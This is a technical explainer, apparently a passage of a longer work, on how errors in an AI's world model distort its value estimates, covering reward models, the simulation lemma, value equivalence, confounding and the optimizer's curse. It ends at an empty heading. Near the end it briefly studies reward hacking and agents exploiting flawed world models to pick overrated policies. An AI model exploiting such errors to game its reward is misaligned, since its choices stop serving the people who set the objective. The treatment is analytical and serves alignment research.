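# How Errors in an AI's World Model Become Errors in Its Value Judgments

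## Judging an action requires predicting what it will do

In artificial intelligence, an *evaluator* is anything that scores actions, answers or plans. A chess program scores moves before it picks one. Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare answers, train a second program to reproduce those judgments, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second program scores highly. Both the people and the second program are evaluators.

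Most actions are good or bad because of their consequences, so anyone or anything that scores an action relies on a prediction, even if nobody writes it down. These predictions come from a *world model*, a representation of how things are and what would follow from each action. A physics simulator inside a robot's planning software is an explicit world model. A language model has an implicit one, spread over billions of weights, and its engineers can't simply look up what it predicts. When the world model is wrong, the score can be wrong too, even if the evaluator ranks outcomes exactly as people would.

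### Probability times worth

The standard way to write this down comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. List the outcomes that an action might have, multiply the probability of each by what it is worth, and add up the products:

score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over every outcome o

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if someone takes action a, and it comes from the world model. U(o) is the worth of that outcome, and it represents values in the everyday sense of what people care about.

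Suppose a hospital program has to recommend one of two treatments, and it scores recovery as 1, no change as 0, and severe harm as −10. Treatment A cures 70% of patients and, according to the program's world model, severely harms 1%. Treatment B cures 50% and harms nobody. A scores 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.60 and B scores 0.50, so the program recommends A. If A actually harms 3% and still cures 70%, its correct score is 0.40, and the program should have recommended B.

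| Treatment | Recovery (1) | No change (0) | Severe harm (−10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, according to the world model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.60 |
| A, in reality | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.40 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

With the true figure, B scores higher. Both calculations use the same values, and the program was right about how often A cures people. It was wrong only about how often A harms them, a small number that is multiplied by a large one. The two treatments tie when A harms 2% of patients, so an error of one percentage point is enough to erase the difference between them.

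A change in values could have produced the same score. If the harm rate stays at 1% but severe harm is valued at −30 instead of −10, Treatment A again scores 0.40. Someone who sees only the 0.40 cannot tell whether it came from a higher predicted harm rate or a stronger aversion to harm, because the calculation multiplies the two together.

### When consequences come in steps

A treatment decision can be scored in a single step, but many actions matter mainly because of what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns by trial and error, has terms for describing this. Lambert (2026) introduces them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, using the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F.

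The *state* is the current temperature, and the *actions* are switching the heater on and switching it off. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". The *transition function*, the predictive part of a world model, gives the probability of each next state after an action. Here it describes how the room warms and cools. The *reward* is how good a state or step is in itself. Here it is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 when it isn't. A *discount*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its size if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away.

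*Value*, in the singular, is a technical term and has little to do with anyone's moral values. It is the total discounted reward to expect from a state onward, given a policy. The value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy after that, is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P is the transition function, and V(s′) is the value of the next state s′, so the sum is the expected value of the next state. The treatment example is the special case with a single step. The immediate reward for giving the drug is 0, there is no discounting, and the three possible next states have values of 1, 0 and −10.

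Suppose the thermostat's room is at 65°F and the discount is 0.9. Once the room is warm, a policy that keeps it warm earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a total discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the heater needs one step to warm the room, switching it on has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If an open window keeps the room from ever warming, switching it on has a value of 0. The reward rule is the same in both cases, and writing it more carefully would not reveal the open window. V also depends on the policy. A warm room has a lower value if the thermostat is about to switch the heater off and leave it off.

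Chatbot training omits most of this machinery. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the state is a user's prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the episode then ends. As Lambert explains, the usual setup has no state transitions and no discounting, which reduces the equation to Q = R. But the answer can still have consequences, such as a patient taking treatment A after reading the chatbot's advice. The equation has no term for the drug's effects, so any prediction of them has to be part of the reward.

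### Evaluators that learn their scores

The thermostat's designer wrote its reward by hand. Nobody knows how to write a rule for good medical advice, so developers use *learned evaluators*, which get their scoring rule from training data. Different kinds of learned evaluators mix prediction with valuation in different proportions.

| Learned evaluator | What it returns | Where prediction comes in |
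|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One score for a whole answer | Wherever the raters made forecasts; the score doesn't separate them out |
| Value function | Expected reward still to come | Everywhere, including a forecast of the system's own later behaviour |
| Outcome reward model | Probability that the final answer will be correct | In the probability; the training labels fix what counts as good |
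| Process reward model | A score for each step of reasoning | Hardly at all if people mark steps right or wrong |
| Language-model judge | A verdict, often with written reasons | Wherever the judging model draws on its own picture of the world |

An outcome reward model and a value function can look almost the same in code because both assign a number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. Lambert distinguishes them by the source of their training targets. An outcome reward model learns from fixed labels that mark each finished answer as correct or incorrect, while a value function learns from the current policy's own attempts, so its targets change whenever the policy changes. A value function can therefore become outdated when the system starts to behave differently, even if the outside world stays the same.

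Process reward models come closest to judging only what a model has already written. Their labels record whether a step is correct, which is different from whether it leads anywhere useful. But developers sometimes label a step by having the model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer, which makes the label a forecast of where the step will lead.

A language-model judge gets its standards from a written prompt. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge returns one verdict covering all of them. That verdict combines accuracy, which is a question of fact, with helpfulness, which is at least partly a guess about what a reader will do with the answer.

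The word "reward" is similarly ambiguous in robotics. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour and found that "reward" could mean a probability of success, a percentage of completion, a preference between two attempts or an expected return. One system, SAFE, needs a forecast because it uses the internal features of the robot's policy to raise an alarm before the robot fails. Another, RoboReward, doesn't need one because it grades an attempt from 1 to 5 after it is over.

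Grading an action after the fact removes errors in prediction, but the grade can still be wrong if the evaluator is mistaken about what happened or about the present state of the world. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, including clips that lacked the camera view needed to tell whether the task was done. None of the evaluators signalled that the view was missing.

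### Training a reward model from comparisons

The reward model is the most common learned evaluator in chatbot training, and its raw material is thin. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers borrow a formula that statisticians use for paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i and assumes that i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

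P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer recommending treatment A to one recommending treatment B, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

Developers add a small output layer to an existing language model so that it produces a single number for each answer. They run both answers through it, compute the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice, and take the negative logarithm of that probability as the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, training makes a large change to the weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. After many thousands of comparisons,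 the network can score answers that no rater has seen, but its scores become less reliable as the answers differ more from the training examples (a problem called distribution shift).

The formula contains only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore only places the treatment advice relative to other answers to the same prompt. It doesn't indicate whether following the advice would do more good than harm.

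The other feature is that a comparison records little. Most developers keep only which option the rater preferred, not how strongly. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but, Lambert reports, dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The formula also omits the rater's reasons. Someone who prefers treatment A because they think it harms 1% of patients produces the same data as someone who knows the true rate and minds harm less. When a learned reward credits a state for what raters expect it to lead to, it treats a means as an end, an error known as reward-value conflation.

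### Mistaken or misaligned?

The hospital program recommends the worse treatment because its world model is wrong about side effects. Researchers disagree about whether this makes it *misaligned*, the field's word for an AI system at odds with what people want. They disagree partly about what the word means and partly about which problems deserve attention.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant may still fail to foresee a bad side effect or be wrong about the person's tastes. For example, it might buy apples because it thinks the person likes them, when the person prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to get the person what they wanted. More knowledge would make it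 a better assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this idea.

An agent that meets a still more demanding ideal can also have false beliefs. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Total alignment*, used the phrase "totally aligned" only for an advanced agent that can tell precisely how good any clearly described outcome is, and can therefore work out the "subjective value" of an action or a plan. To get from the value of outcomes to the value of an action, the agent must predict what the action will do, and the result is "subjective" because the prediction is the agent's own. With the 1% figure in its world model, such an agent would give treatment A the same 0.60.

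Others judge alignment by what the system does. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) describe a common usage in which a system is misaligned whenever its output is less competent than the best possible. They find this usage in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which described models as not aligned with their users because they could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. The hospital program is misaligned in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Arbital's *AI alignment*, a wiki article on the field, rejects the idea of first building an advanced AI and then separately getting good outcomes from it.

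If actions are judged purely by their results, a choice that was sensible at the time can later count as misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI system invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers went on to do severe damage decades later, the original system would be misaligned in retrospect. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable beforehand. Under that approach, the hospital program would be treated fairly if every published trial put the harm rate at 1%, but it would be judged more harshly if it could have found the 3% figure in a journal.

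Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) distinguishes having a good objective from pursuing it well. An agent is *impact aligned* if it doesn't take actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. It is *intent aligned* if the best possible pursuit of its objective would be impact aligned. To be impact aligned in practice, an intent-aligned agent also needs *capability robustness*, the ability to pursue its objective well even in unfamiliar conditions. In these terms, the hospital program has a sound objective but lacks capability robustness.

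The choice of definition affects what people work on. Jha and colleagues give the example of research that reduces hallucinations, which are false statements that language models make confidently. This research counts as alignment work under the competence-based usage. But someone who mainly fears an AI takeover may not welcome it without specific countermeasures, because it makes systems more capable without changing their aims.

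Distinguishing mistaken predictions from bad values also matters because they need different repairs. Suppose a second hospital program has the same 1% figure but counts severe harm as only −3. Like the first, it recommends treatment A, which it scores at 0.67. When both programs are given the true rate, the first lowers A's score to 0.40 and switches to B, while the second lowers it only to 0.61 and still recommends A. Better information corrects the mistaken prediction in both programs but leaves the second program's bad values in place.

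The test is hard to run on a trained network, because a reward model has no separate place to enter a harm rate. One substitute is to read the system's stated reasoning. *ConflictBench* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between humans and AI, has a judge sort failed runs into failures of values and failures of capability. The judge's instructions describe this as a test of intent, but they also tell the judge to record an alignment failure whenever the AI's final action directly causes the bad outcome. An agent that gave treatment A in good faith could therefore be marked as an alignment failure.

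Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, that it is unclear how "motive" applies to an AI system, and that a broader definition would be defensible. A system that is slightly wrong about what a person wants looks like the apple-buyer, but one that is wildly wrong may be impossible to distinguish by its behaviour from a system pursuing something else.

From here on, *value error* means any error in a score, including one caused by a false forecast or a misplaced weight. The term doesn't imply that the system is or isn't aligned. The first hospital program's value error for treatment A is 0.20, all of it caused by an error of two percentage points in its world model.

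## How much a prediction error distorts a value estimate

The hospital program's value error of 0.20 came from a one-step decision. When a decision has consequences over many steps, the same kind of mistake can occur at each step, and the value error can grow much larger. To see how large, we assume for now that the reward is correct everywhere, so any value error comes from the transition function.

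### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 while studying how an agent should explore an unfamiliar environment. It gives an upper bound on the difference between a policy's value in the real world and its value in a world model.

The lemma needs a measure of how wrong the transition function is. For each possible next state, take the difference between the true probability and the modelled one, drop the sign, and add up the differences. The transition error, ε_T, is the largest such total in any state. If a world model moves one percentage point of probability from one next state to another, ε_T is 0.02, because one state loses 0.01 and the other gains 0.01. The reward error, ε_R, is the largest error in the reward of any state. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of γ, Lobel and Parr (2024), in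 *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write the lemma as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

V is the true value and V̂ is the value estimated using the world model. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), as in the thermostat's warm room, so with a discount of γ = 0.99 the highest possible value is 100.

The reward term contains 1/(1 − γ) once, because the same reward error can recur at every step and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The transition term contains it twice, once for the effect of a single mistake and once because the mistake can recur at every later step. In a single mistake, the world model puts ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place. In the worst case, that probability belongs on a state with value 1/(1 − γ) but goes to a state with value 0. Since the next state is one step away, this changes the value estimate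 by at most γ × ε_T/2 × 1/(1 − γ).

A transition error of 0.02 means that the world model misplaces one percentage point of probability per step. With a discount of 0.99 and no reward error, one such mistake shifts the value estimate by at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. Multiplying by 100 to account for repeated mistakes gives 99, so the estimate is guaranteed to be within 99 of the true value, on a scale from 0 to 100. A reward error of 0.01 in every state would add only 1 to this bound.

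### Lobel and Parr's tight bound

That limit of 99 is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step as if none had been misplaced before. At one percentage point per step, the total would reach 200 points after 200 steps, although at most 100 points can be misplaced.

Their own proof tracks how much probability the world and the world model still have in common:

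1. For each possible next state, take the smaller of the true and modelled probabilities, and add these up. The total is the *overlap* of the two distributions. It always equals 1 minus half the summed differences, so after one step it is at least 1 − ε_T/2, or 0.99 in the example.
2. At every later step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the remaining overlap survives. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2) to the power t. In the example, that is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. It shrinks towards zero but never goes below it.
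3. On the overlapping part, the policy collects the same reward in both places. On the rest, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one place and 0 in the other.
4. The difference in expected reward at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives the limit on the value error.

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ × (1 − ε_T/2))

With the numbers above, the limit is 100 − 1/0.0199, or about 49.75. If the rewards are also wrong, the numerator of the second fraction in the formula becomes 1 − ε_R.

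No proof can lower this figure further, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. There are two states, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, and in reality each leads only to itself. The good state is worth 100. Suppose the world model predicts a 1% chance, at each step, of moving from the good state to the bad one and staying there. Under this model, the good state is worth 50.25, about half its true value.

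| Transition error (discount 0.99) | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 |

For very small errors the two limits are nearly equal, because the original limit is the straight-line approximation to the tight one. The discount matters as much as the error. At a discount of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and a transition error of 0.02 can shift the value by at most 0.83, which is 8% of the maximum instead of 50%.

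An agent that uses the world model to choose its policy can lose up to twice the limit, because it may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks.

### Do errors have to compound?

The two-state case is extreme, and real prediction errors need not accumulate this way. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) compared a related limit on value error with the actual error in 525 simulated set-ups. The actual error never exceeded the limit, but in the median case the limit was about 65 times the actual error. In the worst set-ups, the actual error came within a tenth of a percent of the limit.

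Whether errors grow depends partly on the system. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with a constant K, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If each step adds an error of at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

If Δ is 0.1 and K is 0.5, the total error never exceeds 0.2, because each error shrinks by at least half at every step. With the same Δ, the total after ten steps can reach 1.0 if K is 1, and 11.3 if K is 1.5. A heated room loses warmth faster when it is hotter, so a small error in its predicted temperature tends to fade. A small error in the predicted position of a ball balanced on a ridge tends to grow.

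The simulation lemma's error bound grows with the square of the horizon, which is the number of steps that matter, roughly 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "horizon-squared compounding error" a major issue. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replies that the error accumulates only linearly. Both descriptions fit the lemma, because the highest possible value also grows in proportion to the horizon, so the error as a share of that value grows linearly. Jiang adds that almost every algorithm that learns from single transitions does at least this badly, including many that have no world model.

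Jiang attributes the bad reputation of learned world models to how developers train them. The lemma needs the predicted *probabilities* to be close to the true ones, but many systems are trained to minimize the distance between a single predicted next state and the real one. A video model trained this way might predict a blurred frame halfway between two real possibilities. The frame is close to both, but the model has put all its probability on a frame that never occurs, so its transition error is 2, the maximum. The next prediction then starts from an impossible frame. Training on distance is adequate if nearby states have similar values, which is a reasonable assumption for room temperature but not for chess, where moving a piece by one square can lose the game.

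In experiments, how much errors compound seems to depend on the world model as well as on the horizon. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), error grew exponentially in one world model and much less in three others. On a task with a spinning object, it fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without layer normalisation, a standard way to keep a network's internal numbers in range, and in none with it. Predicting in fewer, longer steps can also help. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that one long prediction was more accurate than a chain of short ones from about 1.5 seconds ahead, but less accurate up to one second.

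One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance over many steps. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested three versions of a world model that steers a dot through a two-room arena. The one-step error figures are relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 78% | 54% |
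| 0.41 | 84% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 94% | 20% |

On far goals, the two more accurate versions overshot so badly that they finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent moving at random. Each figure is based on 50 attempts, and each version was trained only once. The least accurate version also saw one past frame instead of three, which could explain the result just as well as its accuracy.

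*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that work on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors compound independently at each step "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In a test where agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. The average error per step would not have predicted which runs failed. The tight bound still holds for the worst case. A long horizon makes a large value error possible, but whether one occurs depends on the system and on where the prediction errors fall.

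### When an error changes a decision

A value error does harm only if it changes what someone does. In the earlier example, the good state is really worth 100, but the estimate based on the world model is 50.25. Suppose the agent can either stay in that state or leave for an alternative whose value it estimates correctly.

| True value of leaving | What the agent does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Stays | 0 |
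| 60 | Leaves | 40 |
| 99 | Leaves | 1 |

The value error is 49.75 in every row. It changes the decision only when it exceeds the gap in value between the two options, and the agent then loses value equal to that gap. A large gap prevents a wrong choice and a tiny gap makes one nearly harmless, so the agent loses the most when the gap and the error are similar in size. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) draws the same conclusion about noisy value estimates.

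If both options have errors, only the difference between the errors affects how they rank. A world model that overrates every treatment by 0.20 still ranks them correctly, while one that overrates A by 0.06 and underrates B by 0.06 can rank A higher even when B is better by 0.10. In a problem with many steps, errors can change the ranking even when the gap between actions is large. If the model badly overrates a later state, it can also overrate the actions that lead there, so that a clearly inferior action appears to be the best.

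### Errors that cost nothing

Some prediction errors don't change the value estimate. Suppose the hospital program believes that 60% of patients on treatment A recover in the first week and 10% in the second, when the true figures are the other way round. Its transition error is 1.0, twenty-five times the 0.04 from the mistaken harm rate. But the program counts any recovery as 1, regardless of the week, so the error doesn't change A's score.

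Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A *Bellman update* is the kind of calculation that gave the value of switching on the thermostat's heater. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states, two world models are *value equivalent* if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

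The definition depends on which policies and functions are chosen. If the hospital starts to count the cost of a second week in bed, the error about recovery times matters. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink but never enlarge the set of equivalent world models, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. In a world with ten states and two actions, ten independent value functions, checked under both actions, are needed to determine the transition function completely.

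This is useful because a world model with limited capacity can't get everything right. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, regardless of which ones affect value. Grimm and colleagues show that it can produce a world model with value errors even when a value-equivalent one is available. They also restricted the capacity of world models for three small tasks, including moving through a grid of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Policies planned with models trained for value equivalence generally did better in the real task than those planned with maximum-likelihood models, most clearly under the tightest restrictions. They interpret MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari, as a large-scale application of the same idea.

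*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses Lobel and Parr's result to argue that better guarantees must now come from a better training objective, because nobody can tighten the general bound. Value equivalence is one candidate, but it requires developers to know in advance which values and policies will matter.

### Errors that a reward check can miss

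Developers often test a world model by comparing the rewards it predicts with the actual rewards. Jiang constructed a case in which this check almost never works. An agent makes a series of left or right moves and receives a reward at the end, 1 if its last move was left and 0 if it was right. A wrong world model matches reality except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time. If the test data come from random moves, only one sequence in 2^n exposes the error, where n is the number of moves. For 30 moves, that is about one in a billion. Until that sequence appears, the wrong model's predictions match every observed reward, yet it values the policy "always go right" at 100 when the true value is 0.

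*Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) proposes checking a world model's predicted states as well as its predicted rewards. "Operator" refers to the model's prediction step, and F is a chosen set of measurable quantities. The procedure starts from a recorded state, feeds the recorded actions to the model for five steps, and compares the result with the state the environment reached. It divides the error in each quantity by how much that quantity normally varies, then combines the errors into one figure, so an error of 1 is as large as the normal variation. Here F contained the model's predicted reward and value, plus the 16 main directions in which its internal description of the next state varied.

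Vakalis applied this to TD-MPC2, a family of agents that plan with a learned world model, on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. The *return* is the total reward from an attempt, and the *Bellman residual* measures the mismatch between the model's values and its rewards plus its later values.

| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
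| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |

With the largest model, the cheetah barely moved. That model's operator error was about nine times that of the best model, while the reward errors of all five models were too small to suggest a problem. Across the five model sizes, the rank correlation with return was −0.90 for operator error, −0.30 for reward error and −0.10 for the Bellman residual (−1 means that higher error always went with lower return).

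This evidence is weaker than it first appears because it comes from only five models and one task, and the largest model plans well on some related tasks. The largest model also had the highest reward error, so the reward check did detect a problem, but on a scale that made it easy to overlook. When Vakalis divided the reward errors by their normal variation too, their correlation with return also became −0.90. Vakalis acknowledges that the new check's advantage is "largely a normalization effect". Its more distinctive use is on world models that don't predict rewards, where a reward check is impossible.

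### Three kinds of world-model error

ε_T is a single number, but world models go wrong in different ways, and the repairs differ. The evaluator may have a false belief about the present state, it may be wrong about what an action causes, or its world model may leave out an outcome altogether.

A program can make a wrong prediction because it starts from a false description of the present. Suppose it accurately predicts how a drug affects people who take blood thinners, but its input doesn't show that this patient takes them. It then applies a correct transition function to the wrong state. Someone can fix this by checking the patient's records, without retraining the program.

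**A wrong causal effect.** A program can also be right about the patient's condition but wrong about the drug's effect. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in three copies of LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video. A simple readout of the model's internal state recovered the cheetah's current speed reasonably well, scoring about 0.6 out of 1. Vakalis then changed the motor commands and compared the resulting change in speed with the model's prediction. Predicting no effect would score 0 on this test, and the three copies scored between −6.33 and −3.36. The readout was partly to blame, since it scored only 0.13 to 0.20 even when it worked from the real outcomes, but the model's predictions scored far lower. Five copies of another world model, PreJEPA, scored close to 0, so not every world model fails this badly.

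Causal errors can also come from accurate data. Suppose doctors usually treat a different illness with drug A in mild cases and drug B in severe ones.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% recover (81 of 90) | 95% recover (9.5 of 10, on average) |
| Severe cases | 30% recover (3 of 10) | 40% recover (36 of 90) |
| All cases | 84% recover | 45.5% recover |

B works better than A for both mild and severe cases, yet A has a much higher overall recovery rate in the records. Severity is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both which drug a patient gets and how the patient does. A program that learns recovery rates from these records without accounting for severity will estimate 84% for A and 45.5% for B. If doctors gave each drug to all 200 patients, half of them mild and half severe, 60% would recover with A and 67.5% with B. The program therefore overrates A by 24 percentage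 points and underrates B by 22, and these errors together are more than enough to reverse B's true lead of 7.5 points.

Statisticians write the program's figure as P(recovery | A), the recovery rate among people who happened to get A. The rate that matters for a decision is P(recovery | do(A)), the rate that would result from giving people A regardless of why they might have received it. More records of the same kind won't remove the difference. The program's predictions would be accurate for new patients as long as doctors kept assigning the drugs in the old way, but would fail once the hospital followed the program's advice and gave A to severe cases. The remedy is to compare patients of equal severity or to assign the drugs at random.

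**A missing outcome.** The hospital program described earlier considers only recovery, no change and severe harm. Suppose treatment A also kills 0.5% of patients, all of whom the program had expected to show no change, and the hospital would value a death at −100. Including these deaths lowers A's score by 0.50, from 0.60 to 0.10, even if the 1% harm rate was right. Adjusting the three existing probabilities can't correct this error, and nobody may have checked what value the program gives to death. The simulation lemma also offers little protection, because it takes the range of possible rewards as given, and a missing outcome may be worse than anything in that range.

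Standard measures of error treat such omissions inconsistently. Asadi and colleagues note that KL divergence, the measure behind maximum likelihood, can become infinite when a world model gives zero probability to outcomes that really happen. But training uses only the outcomes in its data, which may not include a rare one. Other training objectives can favour an omission. In another of Jiang's examples, the first step leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left earns 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right earns the reverse. A wrong world model omits both states and always predicts a third, B, where either move earns 0.5. If training replays random moves and penalises the squared error in predicted reward, the true model has an average loss of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.25. Training would therefore favour the wrong model even with unlimited data, although that model values the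 best policy at 0.5 instead of 1.

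## What happens when an agent optimises against a wrong world model

The limits on value error in the last section hold for any policy, including one chosen without using the world model. An agent that plans searches for the policy with the highest estimated value. A policy can get a high estimate because it is good or because errors in the world model inflate its estimate, and the search selects for both. The agent therefore tends to choose a policy whose value is overestimated.

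### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose the hospital program compares ten treatments, all with a true score of 0.50. Each estimate is right on average but contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimate for a treatment chosen in advance averages 0.50, but the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.65, because the treatment with the highest estimate is usually one whose error raised its score.

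The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for up to ten equally good options and gives a formula that covers longer lists.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the top one, in standard deviations | Its average estimate if all are worth 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
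| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

A short proof also covers options with different true values. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the best option, the one with the highest true value. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error is zero on average, so the difference for the chosen option can't average less than zero.

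The optimizer's curse weakens as the options move further apart in value. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave that overestimate as 0.22. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the earlier figure to a mistake in their simulation.

Picking the option with the highest estimate doesn't favour overestimates when all the options share the same error. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If both errors come from the same uncertain fact, they go in the same direction, and the chosen estimate is too high only half the time.

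When the options are equally good, the curse causes disappointment but no loss. It leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the hospital also has an established treatment known to be worth exactly 0.60. The highest estimate among the ten new treatments exceeds that figure 82% of the time, so the program usually picks a worse treatment. World models are likewise most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, and a search for high values drifts towards situations that the data barely covers.

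Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true scores of new treatments average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, an estimate of 0.70 should shrink to 0.60. With the right prior, this removes the average overestimate, but Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. Random noise is also a mild case, because a world model's errors are often systematic, and an agent can build a policy around a mistake the model makes every time.

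### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers have long complained that agents "exploit" their world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the complaint into a definition. Let J(π) be the value of policy π averaged over the possible starting states, T the real transition function and T′ the world model's. With the reward held fixed, the pair T and T′ is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

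J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

So π is really better, but the world model ranks π′ higher. The first hospital program meets this definition. Always giving treatment B is worth 0.50 and always giving A is worth 0.40, but the program's world model values A at 0.60. A world model that overrates every treatment by the same amount isn't exploitable, however large the error, because it still ranks them correctly. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, since any procedure that picks the highest estimate will choose π′ over π.

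*Reward hacking* has the same form. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a case in which the transition function stays fixed and a wrong reward function reverses the ranking of two policies.

A world model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and *equivalent* to reality if it ranks every pair of policies as they rank in reality, ties included. Setting aside these two special cases, the question is whether any other world model can avoid reversals.

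### Why large policy sets contain reversals

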